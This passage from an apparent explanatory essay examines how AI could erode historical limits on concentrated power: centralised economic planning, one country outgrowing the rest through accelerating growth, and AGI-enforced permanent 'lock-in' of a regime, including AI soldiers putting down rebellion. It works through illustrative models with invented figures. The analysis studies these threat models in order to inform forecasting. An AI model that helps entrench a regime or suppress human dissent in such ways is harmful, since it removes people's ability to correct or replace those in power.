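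Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this limit by turning local knowledge into data that a head office can own and copy, and by letting the head office process far more data than a human manager could. For example, the American retailer Walmart can now learn about its customers' tastes from sales records at headquarters.

Their model contains a headquarters and two local managers, say of cafes. Each party decides how much effort to invest, and its reward depends on what it could produce in different combinations with the others. For a manager, working with everyone has a weight of 1/3, working with headquarters alone 1/6, and working independently 1/2. If headquarters owns both cafes, it can coordinate them, which multiplies the value of a manager's effort in the middle case by λ. If the manager owns the cafe, she can also use it independently,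 and α is the fraction of the value of her effort that she then keeps. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always invests at least as much effort when it owns the cafes, so under this condition central ownership produces more in total. Coordination has to multiply the value by more than 1.6 if a manager working alone would keep a fifth of it, and by more than 2.5 if she would keep half.

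That calculation leaves out Hayek's point about local knowledge. When a cafe is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has, headquarters gains nothing from owning it, and local ownership is better. AI changes this by letting headquarters acquire her knowledge. The first condition then applies again, and centralisation is better wherever coordination matters enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find that the early evidence mostly supports these predictions. They add that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

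Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model shows what would be efficient, and it assumes that the parties choose the owner together, but a dictator can take control without their agreement. People who expect a centre to use their knowledge against them may hide or falsify it, as Soviet factory managers did when they understated what their plants could produce. AI surveillance may catch some of this, but it cannot record what nobody has yet tried to find out. The economy will also become harder to plan if every shop and farm uses AI to make faster and more complicated decisions. A central planner with today's AI might be able to run the economy of 1945 but not one full of other AI systems. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some conditions can still favour decentralisation.

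Without this limit, large territories would become easier to govern. Europe's rulers and China's emperors knew little about their provinces, which is partly why they relied on local officials. A government that could see every tax return and delivery would need fewer of those officials, so fewer people would be in a position to build a rival power base far from the capital.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

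Even a ruler with complete control at home would face other states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or even a set of global norms with effective enforcement. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually, partly because human societies had grown from bands into states and international organisations. The historical evidence from state systems is mixed. The number of European states fell from about 500 to 25, but India showed no progress towards centralisation in 2,300 years.

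*Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (Davidson, 2025) asks whether one state could come to rule the world through economic growth rather than conquest. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output never change, and a head start gives a fixed advantage. AI could make growth accelerate instead, because an economy can manufacture chips and robots much faster than it can raise workers. More output pays for more machines, which produce more output and better technology. If growth accelerates in this way, the same head start gives a growing advantage.

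Suppose the leading country has a quarter of world output. Its output first doubles in four years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The rest of the world follows the same path one year later. The last column shows the leader's share if output everywhere doubled every four years.

| Years | Leader's output | Output of the rest | Leader's share (%) | Share with steady growth (%) |
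|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.8 | 29 | 28 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 33 | 28 |
| 7 | 8 | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| 7.5 | 16 | 16 | 50 | 28 |
| 7.75 | 32 | 19.2 | 63 | 28 |

These numbers are invented. In this example, the leader's gain is small enough to overlook for six years. The leader then comes to produce more than all other countries combined, without taking anything from them by force.

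Growth cannot accelerate forever. Mines, power stations and factories take time to build, and some inputs will run short. If growth in the example stopped once output reached 32 times its starting level, the rest of the world would get there a year after the leader, and the leader's share would fall back to 25%. The advantage would last only if the leader used that year to do something others could not undo, such as disarming them or claiming resources in space.

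The length of the lead also matters. If the rest of the world were three months behind, the leader's output would have to grow 64-fold, instead of 16-fold, before its share reached half. Followers can shorten the delay by copying technology, hiring the leader's engineers or stealing its models, while export controls are meant to lengthen it. A country that tried to grow 16-fold would probably also have to import huge amounts of minerals and machinery from the followers, who could demand a share of the gains or refuse to sell.

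Britain industrialised first and led for decades, but the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that its share of world output rose only from about 5% in 1820 to 9% in 1870. Other countries copied its machines. Britain's economy grew slowly compared with Davidson's scenario, at roughly 2% a year, so this case is better evidence about copying than about what happens when growth accelerates.

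### Rule that does not wear out

A singleton might still collapse from within, as empires have. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to prevent such a collapse for millions of years or longer. They use AGI to mean AI that can do all the relevant work at least as well as people.

Institutions change their aims because founders die, successors interpret instructions differently, and people inside them rebel. An AI system does not age, and its owners can store its goals exactly. They can keep the original version and consult it when a later version faces an unclear case. They can also store many copies and correct any that differ from the rest. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 0.03%, and adding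 more copies lowers it further. AI police and soldiers with the same goals could then put down any human rebellion.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution is feasible, not that one will exist. It would need AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and no outside power strong enough to destroy it. They suppose, for instance, that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. Copying doesn't protect against a mistake in the original, because every copy has it. A ruling group would have to agree on the goals before fixing them forever, and its members would have more to fight over than any previous rulers, because the losers would never get another chance.

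The argument applies to more than dictatorships. The same methods could preserve a partition between two powers, or a constitution that keeps power dispersed, if the powers that set up the arrangement trusted AI systems to enforce its terms. Lock-in therefore makes the distribution of power when it happens unusually important.

### When past rates stop applying

The states in Kemp's survey lasted 326 years on average. If the risk of ending was constant, about 0.3% of states ended each year, and a state had a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years. Every state in the survey depended on human soldiers and officials, so we can't use these figures to predict how long an AI-supported regime would last if it didn't need them.

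How much AI would change the rate of collapse depends on which causes it removed. Suppose six in ten past collapses happened because soldiers, officials or subjects withdrew their support, and the other four had causes such as invasion and drought. If AI removed only the first group of causes, the average lifetime would rise to about 815 years, and the chance of lasting a thousand years to 29%. Those are large increases, but a regime could last for millions of years only if it also eliminated nearly all the remaining causes, including foreign rivals.

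AI could also add new causes of breakdown. If all of a state's ministries and weapons ran on one model, a single flaw or successful hack could disable everything at once. An additional 1% risk of this each year would cut the average lifetime from 815 years to about 89, far below the historical figure. Past rates therefore do not set a lower or upper limit on how long such a regime would last.

For now the old limits are mostly intact. Armies consist of people, the United States and China both have advanced AI, and even the leading developers have trouble keeping their models within bounds. Forecasts for the next few years can still start from the historical record, but they should depart from it as particular limits weaken. Several of these limits are observable: how many people would have to obey before an army could act against its own government, how many months the second most advanced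 country is behind the first in AI, and how long AI systems can work unsupervised without breaking their instructions.
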